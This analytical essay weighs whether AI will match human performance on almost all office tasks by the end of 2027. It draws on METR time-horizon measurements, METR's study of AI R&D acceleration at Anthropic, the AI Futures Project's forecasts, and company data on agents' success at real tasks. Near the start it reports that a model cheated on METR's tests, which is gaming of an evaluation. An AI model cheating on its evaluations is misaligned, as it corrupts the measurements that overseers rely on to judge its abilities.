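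METR's tests are also becoming too easy. METR (2026) updated its tasks in January 2026 but acknowledged that relatively few of them were too hard for the latest models. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. In June, METR could not give a reliable figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated. Its horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if METR excluded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if METR counted them as successes. METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust, so anyone extending the trend since mid-2026 has had to start from an uncertain number.

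### From half a day to a year

Suppose that the best AI of December 2026 has a horizon of four hours at 80% success. A working week of 40 hours is ten times longer, which takes log₂(10) ≈ 3.3 doublings. A working year of 2,000 hours is 500 times longer and takes log₂(500) ≈ 9.0 doublings. The dates are as follows:

| Target | If the horizon doubles every 4 months | If it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
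| 40-hour week | 13 months (January 2028) | 23 months (November 2028) |
| 2,000-hour year | 36 months (December 2029) | 63 months (March 2032) |

All four dates fall after the end of 2027, the earliest by only a few weeks. The horizon would have to double about every six weeks to reach a working year by the end of 2027.

The results depend heavily on the starting point. If the 80% horizon is already eight hours, every date in the four-month column comes four months earlier, and the horizon reaches a 40-hour working week in September 2027. A forecaster could also accept 50% success, though few employers would keep someone who failed at half of their projects. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 12 hours in February 2026. If that doubles every four months, it reaches 40 hours by September 2026 and 2,000 hours by the summer of 2028.

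The doubling time may not stay constant. If the next doubling takes four months and each one after that takes 10% less time than the one before, nine doublings take about 24 months instead of 36. Under the same assumption, the horizon would become infinite after 40 months. This is somewhat plausible, because an AI that can notice and repair its own mistakes might do long tasks almost as reliably as short ones. But the doubling time could also lengthen. Reinforcement learning may have given a boost that fades once it takes up a large share of companies' training budgets, because they can then no longer increase it so quickly.

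Nobody knows how long a horizon the 2026–2027 claim requires. Most office tasks take minutes or hours, so AI with a reliable horizon of one week might do almost all of them. But people often do a short task well because of what they learned over months on the job. METR chose its tasks to capture skills for research and software engineering, so even a one-year horizon would be little direct evidence of how well AI can do nursing administration or sales. Second Thoughts argued in 2025 that the study provides little evidence about AGI, except against the most aggressive forecasts. Horizons have grown faster since then, which weakens the objection about speed but not the one about which tasks METR measures.

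### Anthropic's progress at about twice its earlier rate

The arithmetic leaves a gap that faster progress could close, and METR published evidence of such progress in November 2026. METR staff spent eleven weeks studying how much AI speeds up research and development (R&D) at Anthropic for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

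METR's effort involved about two and a half full-time people and fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment. Its staff saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, along with data on training, staff numbers and the use of AI, but didn't try the models themselves.

METR's main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. METR found that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that with public models alone, one could argue that there was a single jump with Anthropic's Mythos model and no lasting change of pace. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which then builds better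 AI still.) The newer, unreleased models make a lasting change more likely.

The confidence interval makes the estimate look more precise than it is. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how difficult the benchmark tasks are, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. When it included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. METR offers two possible explanations for this lower figure. Anthropic's early scores may have been too low, in which case some of the doubling would come from a slow start, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

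METR also says it may have overestimated the acceleration, because AECI focuses on tasks with checkable answers or because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. It may instead have underestimated the acceleration, because some growth rates had recently risen further and AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that evidence had been removed, but not what it was. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that the redactions make the work harder to check. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports his argument that the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a road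 map" for going faster. METR wrote that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal.

Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, so it had a reason to want a report of rapid progress, but the available evidence doesn't suggest that it pushed METR towards one. In its August risk report, Anthropic had said AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. METR thought the public report understated the acceleration, and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. According to thezvi, the METR team also hadn't expected a large acceleration when it began. But the team was not unanimous, and much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

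### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause. It thinks other factors played a large part in late 2025, before AI became the main one. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration, but METR doesn't think these can explain why it lasted.

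The interviews support both explanations. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program and now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff said on average that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR was right to give these answers little weight, because an engineer who writes a program 12 times faster may still wait just as long for the computers to run it.

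Staff had also reported that Mythos made them four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that AI had sped up the company's labour by a factor of only about 1.55, and adds that well-informed employees would probably give a figure closer to 1.5 than to 4.

Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project use METR's two estimates to calculate that AI alone speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7. One way to get this figure is to treat the causes as factors that multiply to 2, with AI contributing 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74 and everything else 2^0.2 ≈ 1.15. If the total speedup is anywhere in METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3, the same method gives between 1.2 and 2.4 for AI.

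Speeding up all progress 1.7-fold requires much more than a 1.7-fold gain in staff productivity, because progress also depends on computing power, which AI assistance doesn't increase. Redwood Research estimates that engineers would have to work ten times faster.

The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano dispute this explanation, having found that greater spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. Their finding is compatible with METR's finding about training, because a company can also spend more on researchers, data and computing power for experiments. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify in Mythos to human research rather than AI assistance. If AI's share of the acceleration were 40% instead of 80%, its contribution would fall from a factor of 1.7 to about 1.3 (2^0.4).

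METR has internal data, but it can't show most of the data behind the 80% figure, and Anthropic's own staff don't agree on one. The evidence that Anthropic is progressing faster is considerably stronger than the evidence that AI is the cause.

For a forecast that only reaches the end of 2027, the pace of progress matters more than its cause. The remaining 13 months would bring as much progress as 17 months used to if the pace is 1.3 times the earlier rate, 26 months if it is double, and 39 months if it is triple. Rodriguez illustrates the scale with Claude, which in late 2023 was a chatbot that couldn't look at a photo. By late 2025, Anthropic said that it could work alone for more than 30 hours and build an entire messaging app. The most persuasive case for 2027 is that a similar leap will follow from the level of late 2026, since this requires no further acceleration.

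Whether the acceleration can continue depends on its cause. Anthropic could not keep increasing its spending at an ever faster rate, but each better model could speed up work on the next. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a naive extrapolation of this feedback implies superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

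Anthropic made two years' worth of progress in the past year. As a toy extrapolation, suppose that every two years' worth of progress doubles the speed. The next two years' worth then takes six months, the two after that three months, and so on, and the whole series takes no more than a year. If each step raises the speed by only 20%, the next one takes ten months and the series takes five years. The date therefore depends mostly on how much faster each generation of models makes the next, which nobody has yet measured. METR saw no sign of bottlenecks that would stop further progress within twelve months, but its view of them had changed several times during the assessment, and it wasn't confident.

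### The AI Futures forecast of November 2026

The AI Futures Project had already been looking for a better basis for its forecasts than time horizons. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they didn't know which time horizon, if any, would correspond to an "Automated Coder", an AI so good at programming that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for code. They preferred to extrapolate "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up engineers.

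The simplest version of this method assumes that the uplift minus one grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo assumed that AI already made engineers twice as fast, that the uplift minus one doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028. Anthropic's staff surveys suggested a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which would move the date to November 2027.

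The starting value was very uncertain. A METR study had found that AI made programmers only 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, though METR thought this too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. An Anthropic survey in April had given a factor of 4. After combining all their evidence, Kokotajlo gave a median date of November 2027 for an Automated Coder, Halstead gave January 2029 and Lifland gave January 2030.

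On 10 November, five days after METR's report, the group published much earlier dates. It now concentrated on a more demanding milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which is AI so good at AI research that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than the AI. All the authors now think that SAR will probably arrive in 2027. In August even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50% chance before 2029. They extrapolated in several ways:

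| Method | What it extends | SAR arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | AI's recent gains in judging which experiments are worth doing | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | the speed-up that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | how much of its R&D work Anthropic has automated | late 2027 |
| Uplift per index point | the growing speed-up from each additional ECI point | July or December 2027 |
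| Tom Davidson's toy model | AI improving its own software | some time in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | simulations that match METR's estimates | February 2027 |

The estimate based on research taste is July or September, depending on whether it allows for uncertainty in the model's parameters. The later estimate based on uplift per index point assumes that staff reported their own speed-up accurately, and the earlier one assumes that AI gave no meaningful help until twelve months ago. In Davidson's model, superintelligence arrives in about a year, but only if AI can keep improving itself through better software, without more chips.

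The filtered model gives the earliest date. Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulations from their existing model in which AI made progress 1.7 times faster by November 2026. In the median remaining simulation, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher in September. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, which implies slower growth since then, SAR arrived later.

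Five of the six methods point to 2027, but they are not independent. Most of them use Anthropic's data about itself, and METR's estimate influenced Lifland and colleagues more than anything else. If that estimate is too high, most of the dates are too early. Before the report, even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4% chance to a 1.7-fold speed-up by November 2026. Lifland and colleagues conclude that their model was wrong, which is reasonable, but such a surprising result is also some reason to doubt the measurement. They published quickly and acknowledge that the modelling may contain errors, though they think it very unlikely that any would undermine their main conclusions.

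### From AI research to all white-collar work

The AI Futures Project estimates a 35–65% chance that AI will meet its top-expert standard, TED-AI, before 2028. The forecast covers the work of accountants, lawyers and managers, but nearly all the evidence for it comes from AI research.

The authors' forecasts imply that they expect TED-AI to follow soon after SAR. TED-AI would have to beat the best AI researchers too, so it can hardly arrive before SAR. Suppose one of the authors gives SAR an 80% chance of arriving before 2028 and TED-AI a 65% chance. That author must then think that if SAR arrives before 2028, TED-AI has about an 81% chance of doing so too (0.65 ÷ 0.8). If SAR came in September 2027, TED-AI would have only three or four months to follow.

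One argument for such speed is that a company with SAR could run many copies of it, each better than the best human researchers at finding out why AI fails at some kind of work. The copies could write practice tasks for insurance or tax law, train new models on them and test the results. Much office work also uses abilities that AI research requires, such as reading long documents, planning and writing clearly.

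AI companies are unusually well placed to automate their own research. The people who build the AI are experts in the work, the work is already done on computers, and experiments often give measurable results within hours or days. By contrast, a lawyer may not learn for years whether a contract holds up in a dispute. Doing a job well also often requires information from an employer's private files or colleagues' heads, which even a brilliant AI researcher can't deduce. A company would also need time to train a new model after its AI had found a better method. When the AI Futures Project added this delay to its forecasting model in August, very fast progress after automation became less likely.

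METR's findings don't show that even the first step is near. Staff told METR's team that AI mostly assists human researchers, with only some signs that fully autonomous work will soon play a larger role. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, OpenAI's own target for an AI researcher is March 2028, three months too late for the claim.

TED-AI also differs slightly from the 2026–2027 claim. It requires more capable AI than the scoring rule for the end of 2027 does, but it allows three months of preparation, while the rule allows only what a new employee would get. The 35–65% range is a fair estimate of the probability the AI Futures Project would give the claim, assuming nobody deliberately slows AI down. A 20% chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent arrival in 2027 would lower the range to 28–52%.

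On 25 November 2026, Shane Legg of Google DeepMind put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with 65% as his provisional estimate. He has followed the question for much longer than most forecasters, but he too helps to run a company that sells AI. His standard is also lower than Amodei's. A minimal AGI might understand a letter from the tax office as well as an ordinary adult and still be worse at accounting than most accountants, so Legg's estimate implies a probability below 65% for the 2026–2027 claim.

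## The case for a later date

People who expect AI this capable to arrive after 2027 disagree by decades about when. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thinks AGI needs a few more years. In spring 2026, the expert panel LEAP gave a median date of 2050. Yann LeCun, for many years the chief AI scientist at Meta, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry, argue that present methods won't produce such AI.

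People who expect a later date suspect that AI does much worse at ordinary work than at tasks prepared for scoring. The evidence for this used to be mostly anecdotal. In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Google published figures on how often AI succeeds at tasks their own staff give it, and these are now the strongest data in favour of a later date.

### Hassabis's two to three years

Of these people, Hassabis has the forecast closest to Amodei's. The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026 that he expected AGI within two to three years, or by about October 2029. He added, "I'm updating nearer and nearer." The even odds Amodei gave in February 2026 put his median between February 2028 and February 2029, so their dates are less than a year apart.

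They are also predicting different things, since Hassabis's AGI must have every human cognitive ability. He has proposed testing whether a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 can derive general relativity, which office jobs such as accounting don't require. His date therefore counts against the 2026–2027 claim only if the abilities he finds missing also matter in office work, as some of them probably do. In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) listed continual learning, long-lasting memory and planning over weeks, months or years among the abilities it believes are essential for frontier AI, and said it was researching them.

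### What OpenAI's agents finish on their own

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported success rates for tasks that the company's researchers gave to coding agents between January and July. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded and estimated how long it would have taken a person. OpenAI left out tasks with an uncertain outcome, and any point on its graph with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users, but did not give the total number of tasks. Humans intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

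A second report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026), focused on what agents complete alone. Their estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), OpenAI warned that some of this gain may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate.

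The rates differ greatly by type of work. The table also includes figures from two news reports on the same document, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and the Russian *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Type of task at OpenAI | Agents succeed alone |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
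| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving (running finished models) | 25% |

These are tasks inside an AI company, where the staff know the agents' weaknesses better than almost anyone and most of the work is digital. An insurance office would probably get worse results at first.

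### Sixteen minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google

In November, *The Real World vs the Graphs*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, compared such company data with the benchmark forecasts. Naam estimates that agents can complete tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with an 80% success rate. He had already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools.

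Naam estimated the benchmark time horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from 37 benchmarks. Among models that METR has tested, the 80% time horizon doubles with a gain of about five points on the index, so an index score can be used to estimate a horizon that METR hasn't measured. The resulting estimates are about nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long as the companies' real tasks. The forecast in the original *AI 2027* scenario, which the AI Futures Project published in 2025, was too high by a factor of more than 100.

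Naam also found that OpenAI's 80% figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend implies. OpenAI's published rates allow a rough check over a slightly longer period. Suppose that the two groups consist of tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints of their ranges, and that the odds of success fall by a constant factor with each doubling of task length. In October the odds were 46:54 for the shorter group and 35:65 for the longer one, so a doubling multiplied them by 0.63. Extending that curve in both directions, and doing the same for March, gives these task lengths:

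| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

This matches Naam's 16 minutes partly by luck, because the calculation includes none of his adjustments and extends the curve far below the shortest task in the two groups. At 50% success, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's agents could complete grew almost as fast as it did on METR's benchmark, but at 80% it hardly grew at all. The agents became much better at long tasks without becoming dependable on short ones, so Naam's finding of slow growth depends on the success rate he chose.

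Eighty per cent is the more sensible choice for the 2026–2027 claim, but the claim compares AI with humans, and OpenAI did not measure how often a person would have succeeded at the same requests. A skilled engineer who couldn't ask about a vague instruction would also fail sometimes.

### Where the gap comes from

Part of the gap depends on whose time is used as the human baseline. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025), which introduced METR's horizons, used the times of people who had relevant expertise but could still be new to the program they were working on. Someone who knows the program well may be much faster, by up to tenfold according to Naam. If the difference were a full tenfold, only a 3.3-fold gap would remain.

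The faster time is the relevant one for the claim, because an employer would compare AI with the employee who already knows the files. The difference in timing therefore doesn't make the benchmark forecasts better evidence for the claim. OpenAI's times may also not be expert times, because a classifier estimated them. If it estimated how long an ordinary programmer would take, the difference in timing explains little of the gap.

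Ambiguous requests and broken tools lower any agent's success rate, and they shorten the measured horizon much more at 80% success than at 50%. Suppose that they make 15% of requests impossible. To succeed at 80% of all requests, an agent must then succeed at 94% of the feasible ones (0.80 ÷ 0.85), which means odds of 16:1 instead of 4:1. If each doubling of task length multiplies the odds by 0.63, task length must be halved three times to reach those odds, so the measured horizon is only an eighth of the true one. At 50% success, the same 15% would shorten it by a factor of only 1.7. Naam writes that uncertainty about his adjustment doesn't change his overall conclusions much, but an 80% horizon is very sensitive to the share of impossible requests.

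Staff also choose which tasks to give agents, which can distort the figures in either direction. The success rate overstates agents' ability if staff keep the most difficult work for themselves, and it hides improvement if staff give better agents harder tasks. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* supports the second possibility. As its coding agent Codex improved, users moved from short interactions to longer and more difficult tasks, and by May 2026 more than 70% of them had asked for something that would take a person over an hour.

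The benchmark has its own bias. *Against the METR graph* (Witkin) cites METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real ones: a computer can score all of them, none involve other agents to work with or compete against, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few punish mistakes. METR's estimates are also imprecise. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 50% success, a 13-fold range. Any ratio between a benchmark horizon and a real one, including Naam's 33, is therefore approximate.

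### How long a 33-fold gap takes to close

A factor of 33 is about five doublings. If the length of real tasks that agents can complete doubles every four months, they will need about 20 months to do at work what the benchmark suggests they can do today. *metr time horizons now 10x year* puts growth before 2024 at about threefold a year and forecasts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. At threefold a year, the gap would take about 38 months to close.

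It would take longer still if the benchmark horizon keeps growing faster than the real one. If benchmark horizons doubled every four months and real ones every eight, then after a year the benchmark horizon would be eight times as long and the real one 2.8 times as long. The gap between them would have grown from 33-fold to 93-fold.

It is simpler to leave the benchmark out and start from 16 minutes in October 2026:

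| Real task length doubles every | 40-hour week at 80% success | 2,000-hour year at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | March 2029 | early 2031 |
| 7 months | end of 2030 | spring 2034 |
| 19 months | 2038 | 2047 |

None of these dates is close to 2027. The last row extends seven months of data by up to two decades, so it deserves little weight. An 80% horizon could also jump if OpenAI removed a few common causes of failure, such as faulty tools. And if a horizon of eight hours is enough for almost all office tasks, a model would reach it around the start of June 2028 with a four-month doubling time, about five months after the end of 2027.

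METR would probably reply that its staff measured faster progress directly. Two weeks after METR's study of Anthropic, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported evidence from METR's tests of public models and concluded that the abilities relevant to AI research are improving quickly and becoming harder to measure. Naam himself credits METR with recognising the gap between benchmarks and real work and trying to reduce it.

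Naam's figures and METR's can both be right. An agent that fails often can still speed up a researcher who runs several copies, discards the failures and repairs the rest. Infobae reports that in a small poll at OpenAI, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather have the latest internal model than a mid-career human engineer with a 2024 model. Agents worked the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher each day, 11 times as much as in May. This is a good reason to expect faster AI research, but the 2026–2027 claim requires AI that does the individual tasks better than the people who now do them.

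### No doubling at OpenAI or Google

The strongest argument for 2027 was that Anthropic now makes progress about twice as fast as before. Neither of its two main competitors has reported anything similar. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. That is 17% faster than the 14 points a year Epoch AI estimates for the leading models since late 2024. Some of the difference may not be real, because OpenAI's models score higher on OpenAI's version of the index than on the original.

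Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report for a model released in October, reports "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". According to the report, parts of the work are becoming automated, but humans remain involved.

The three companies measured different things, and each has reasons to report fast or slow progress. Google, for example, might face awkward questions about safety if it reported that its AI was rapidly improving itself. Still, if AI assistance were enough to double the rate of progress, OpenAI should have seen more than 17%, since its median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October. Anthropic may have found a better way to use AI in research, or it may have gained more from new staff and spending, which would make its recent pace a poor guide to 2027.

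### Learning on the job

New employees are often of little use in their first month but valuable after a year, because colleagues correct them and they remember the corrections. A language model does most of its learning before it starts work. It can reread notes from earlier sessions, but its daily work doesn't ordinarily change the model itself. In a June 2025 essay, Dwarkesh Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and giving the next one written instructions about what went wrong. However good the instructions, no student would play well at the first attempt.

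In his February 2026 conversation with Patel, Amodei answered that this might not be a barrier. A model begins with far more knowledge than any new employee, and can then read a great deal about the job at once. A model that can take in a million tokens (word fragments) has room for about 750,000 words. At 150 words a minute, that is 83 hours of speech, or about two working weeks of uninterrupted meetings. This is plenty of room for an employer's rules, but not for a year of cases. Google DeepMind says it is aiming for memory that lasts far longer than today's models can manage in this way.

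An experiment from 2026 suggests that AI agents can have useful information and still fail to act on it well. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes how a team based at Princeton gave agents six days to investigate the main questions of two unpublished papers on AI. The agents could ask AI reviewers for criticism, and those reviewers noticed many of the faults that human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats to their findings and continuing in the same unpromising direction. Agents that respond to criticism this way wouldn't learn much from a year in a job.

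Many office tasks need little of this kind of learning. Translating a police report is much the same on the first day in a job as on the five-hundredth. Whether continual learning is a reason to expect such AI after 2027 depends on how much of people's work involves tasks whose rules nobody has written down, such as deciding which customers to believe.

### Work without an automatic check

Reinforcement learning needs a way to tell good answers from bad ones. A computer can check whether a program passes its tests, but a business plan may take years to fail, and even then people will disagree about why. If models improve mainly on tasks where a computer can check the answer, their progress in mathematics and programming is weak evidence of similar progress in management.

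Amodei takes this objection more seriously than the one about learning. It accounts for about half of the 10% chance he gave in February 2026 that a "country of geniuses" will take more than ten years. He replies that models trained on checkable tasks also get better at other things, because skills carry over. He was more confident of this over ten years than over one or two.

The Princeton experiment tested this kind of work. The agents had thousands of dollars for computing and AI services. The researchers who wrote the original papers judged the results and rejected both of the agents' papers. The agents had proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but quickly abandoned them based on poor or synthetic data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed their approach afterwards. In both runs, they left more than half of their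 budget for AI services unspent, although the instructions encouraged them to use it. AI as Normal Technology acknowledges that the reviewers knew an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Two papers are also a very small sample.

OpenAI's breakdown by type of work is some evidence against the objection that the lack of an automatic check is the main obstacle. Its agents did better at communication (69%) and analysis (58%), which are hard to check automatically, than at writing code for running models (25%), which engineers can test. However, the classifier may have been lenient with written messages, or the coding tasks may have been longer.

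Agents can also fall behind people on tasks whose results can be measured exactly. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test in which six models tried to shorten the training time of a small language model. Volunteers had already cut it from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated that further human work costs about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed, and let each AI spend up to $10,000. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, achieved gains of about 1% and 1.5%. Agents were good value for small improvements, but people became cheaper above a budget that was no higher than $3,300. The project's maintainer thought that about 70% of the AI's ideas were usable in principle, though many weren't very original.

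These models are no longer the newest, and AI has become better at choosing experiments since then. That is partly why the AI Futures Project brought its dates forward in November. The common weakness in these tests is poor persistence with a difficult idea, which could improve with the next generation of models or could prove hard to fix. The OpenAI researchers said in November that they were still better judges of ideas than the agents, but one of them was not at all sure this would last.

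### Physical skill

Robots still struggle with some tasks that most people find easy. eesel AI's *Gemini Robotics 2* quotes Google DeepMind's results for its 2026 robot model, which succeeded in 89.6% of attempts at inserting parts precisely with a two-fingered gripper. With a human-like hand, it succeeded in only 40% of attempts at handling a ziplock bag. Google DeepMind called such multi-fingered work "challenging" and said its robots still needed to get faster.

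Amodei's reply depends mostly on his definition of powerful AI, which doesn't require a body. The scoring rule for the end of 2027 also excludes physical tasks. Anyone who takes "almost all tasks" to include cooking, plumbing and nursing can already be fairly confident that the claim will fail.

### LeCun, Marcus and the limits of language models

LeCun thinks that language models don't understand how the world works and can't learn this from text. In a March 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he compared the amount of data a model learns from with the amount a child sees. A large language model of the time had learned from about 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text, more than a person could read in 100,000 years. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and takes in roughly 20 million bytes a second through the eyes, for a total of about 10¹⁵ bytes, or 50 times as much. LeCun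 left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded a company to build "world models", which learn to predict what will happen in a situation and what an action would change.

This is a good argument about robots and everyday common sense, but it is weaker for tax returns, which people learn about mostly by reading too. Companies also now train their models on images as well as text.

LeCun also argues that a language model is more likely to fail the longer its answer is, and OpenAI's figures can be used to test this. A model produces its answer piece by piece. If each piece has a probability *e* of going irreparably wrong, an answer of *n* pieces is right with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. Doubling the length of a task would then square the probability of success. In October, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of tasks of two to four hours, so they should have completed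 about 21% (0.46²) of tasks twice as long. They completed 35%. In March, they should have completed 5% of the longer tasks and completed 13%. Long tasks fail less often than LeCun's formula predicts, perhaps because agents notice and repair many of their mistakes, or because success depends more on the type of task than on its length.

Marcus's main complaint is that AI is unreliable. In May 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's Mythos model had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, measured by how long the tasks take people, and some commentators panicked. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus pointed out that this estimate was for a 50% success rate and that nobody had data for 95% or 99%. It also covered only software tasks, so it was no reason to think that Mythos could watch a new two-hour film and discuss the plot sensibly, let alone do most of what people can do in 16 hours.

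The company data from the autumn support Marcus on reliability. The curve fitted to OpenAI's October success rates reaches 95% only for tasks of about a minute and a half, although failures at that level probably reflect unclear requests more than the agents' limits.

Marcus also attributes much of the recent progress to conventional software that companies have built around language models, such as programs that run code and check answers. He thinks this vindicates neurosymbolic AI, the combination of neural networks and explicit rules that he favors. If he is right, enlarging language models may not be enough. But Amodei predicted what AI systems would be able to do, whatever their design, and a language model with a code checker is still an AI system. By Marcus's own account, the companies have begun to adopt his methods.

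### How an expert panel arrives at 2050

The LEAP panel's median date is 22 years after 2027, the end of the predicted period. Some of the difference comes from the question, which requires AI to meet the panel's standard in every mainly non-physical occupation.

Requiring AI to meet the standard in every occupation can make the date much later. Suppose there are 300 such occupations, and that by some year AI has a 99% chance of meeting the standard in any one of them. If the occupations were independent, the chance of meeting it in all 300 would be only 5% (0.99³⁰⁰). They aren't independent, since a better model helps with most jobs at once, but a single occupation in which AI falls short is enough to postpone AGI as the panel defines it. It would not make the 2026–2027 claim false, because that claim covers only "almost all" tasks. Researchers in the survey by Grace and colleagues also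 gave a much later date for automating every occupation than for doing every task.

The best argument that AI will need decades is that the last few tasks are difficult, and progress on them could be very slow even if progress on the average task is steady. In real workplaces, as Lee points out, tasks depend on other tasks and other people, goals change during the work, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is any good. AI may have to overcome these problems separately in law, teaching and sales, with less data in each field than programmers have provided.

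The median of 2050 is the middle of the panel's answers, with as many earlier dates as later ones. It could equally come from a panel that mostly chose the 2040s and 2050s or from one split between 2030 and 2100. The panel gave its forecast in spring 2026, before METR's study of Anthropic and before OpenAI and Google published their figures on real tasks. Those two kinds of evidence point in opposite directions, so it isn't obvious whether a well-informed panel should now give an earlier or later date.

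Many individual forecasters moved to earlier dates in November. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi discusses new forecasts by Patel, the AI Futures Project and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who expects very rapid progress very soon. thezvi thinks these changes go in the right direction and that ruling out superintelligence in 2027 is a clear mistake. But he puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in that year somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

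## How past predictions of human-level AI turned out

People have predicted human-level AI since the 1950s, and every predicted date that has passed was too early. In the last two years, however, most forecasters expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. Both facts are relevant to how much to trust a date like 2027.

### The early failures

The best-known failed prediction is by Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, who wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". People usually quote it from Simon (1965), *The shape of automation for men and management*, but Muehlhauser (2016), who checked many early forecasts against their sources, dates it to 1960. By either date, Simon was wrong about what machines would be able to do, but he was not predicting an economy without workers. In the same essay, he expected people to keep an advantage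 in rough physical work, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face services. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, treats the essay as an argument about how people and machines would divide the work.

Writers often quote Marvin Minsky, another founder, as saying in 1970 that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away. The quotation comes from a Life magazine article, and Minsky denied saying it. Muehlhauser lists plain errors in the article, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald". A safer example is Minsky's own written prediction from 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

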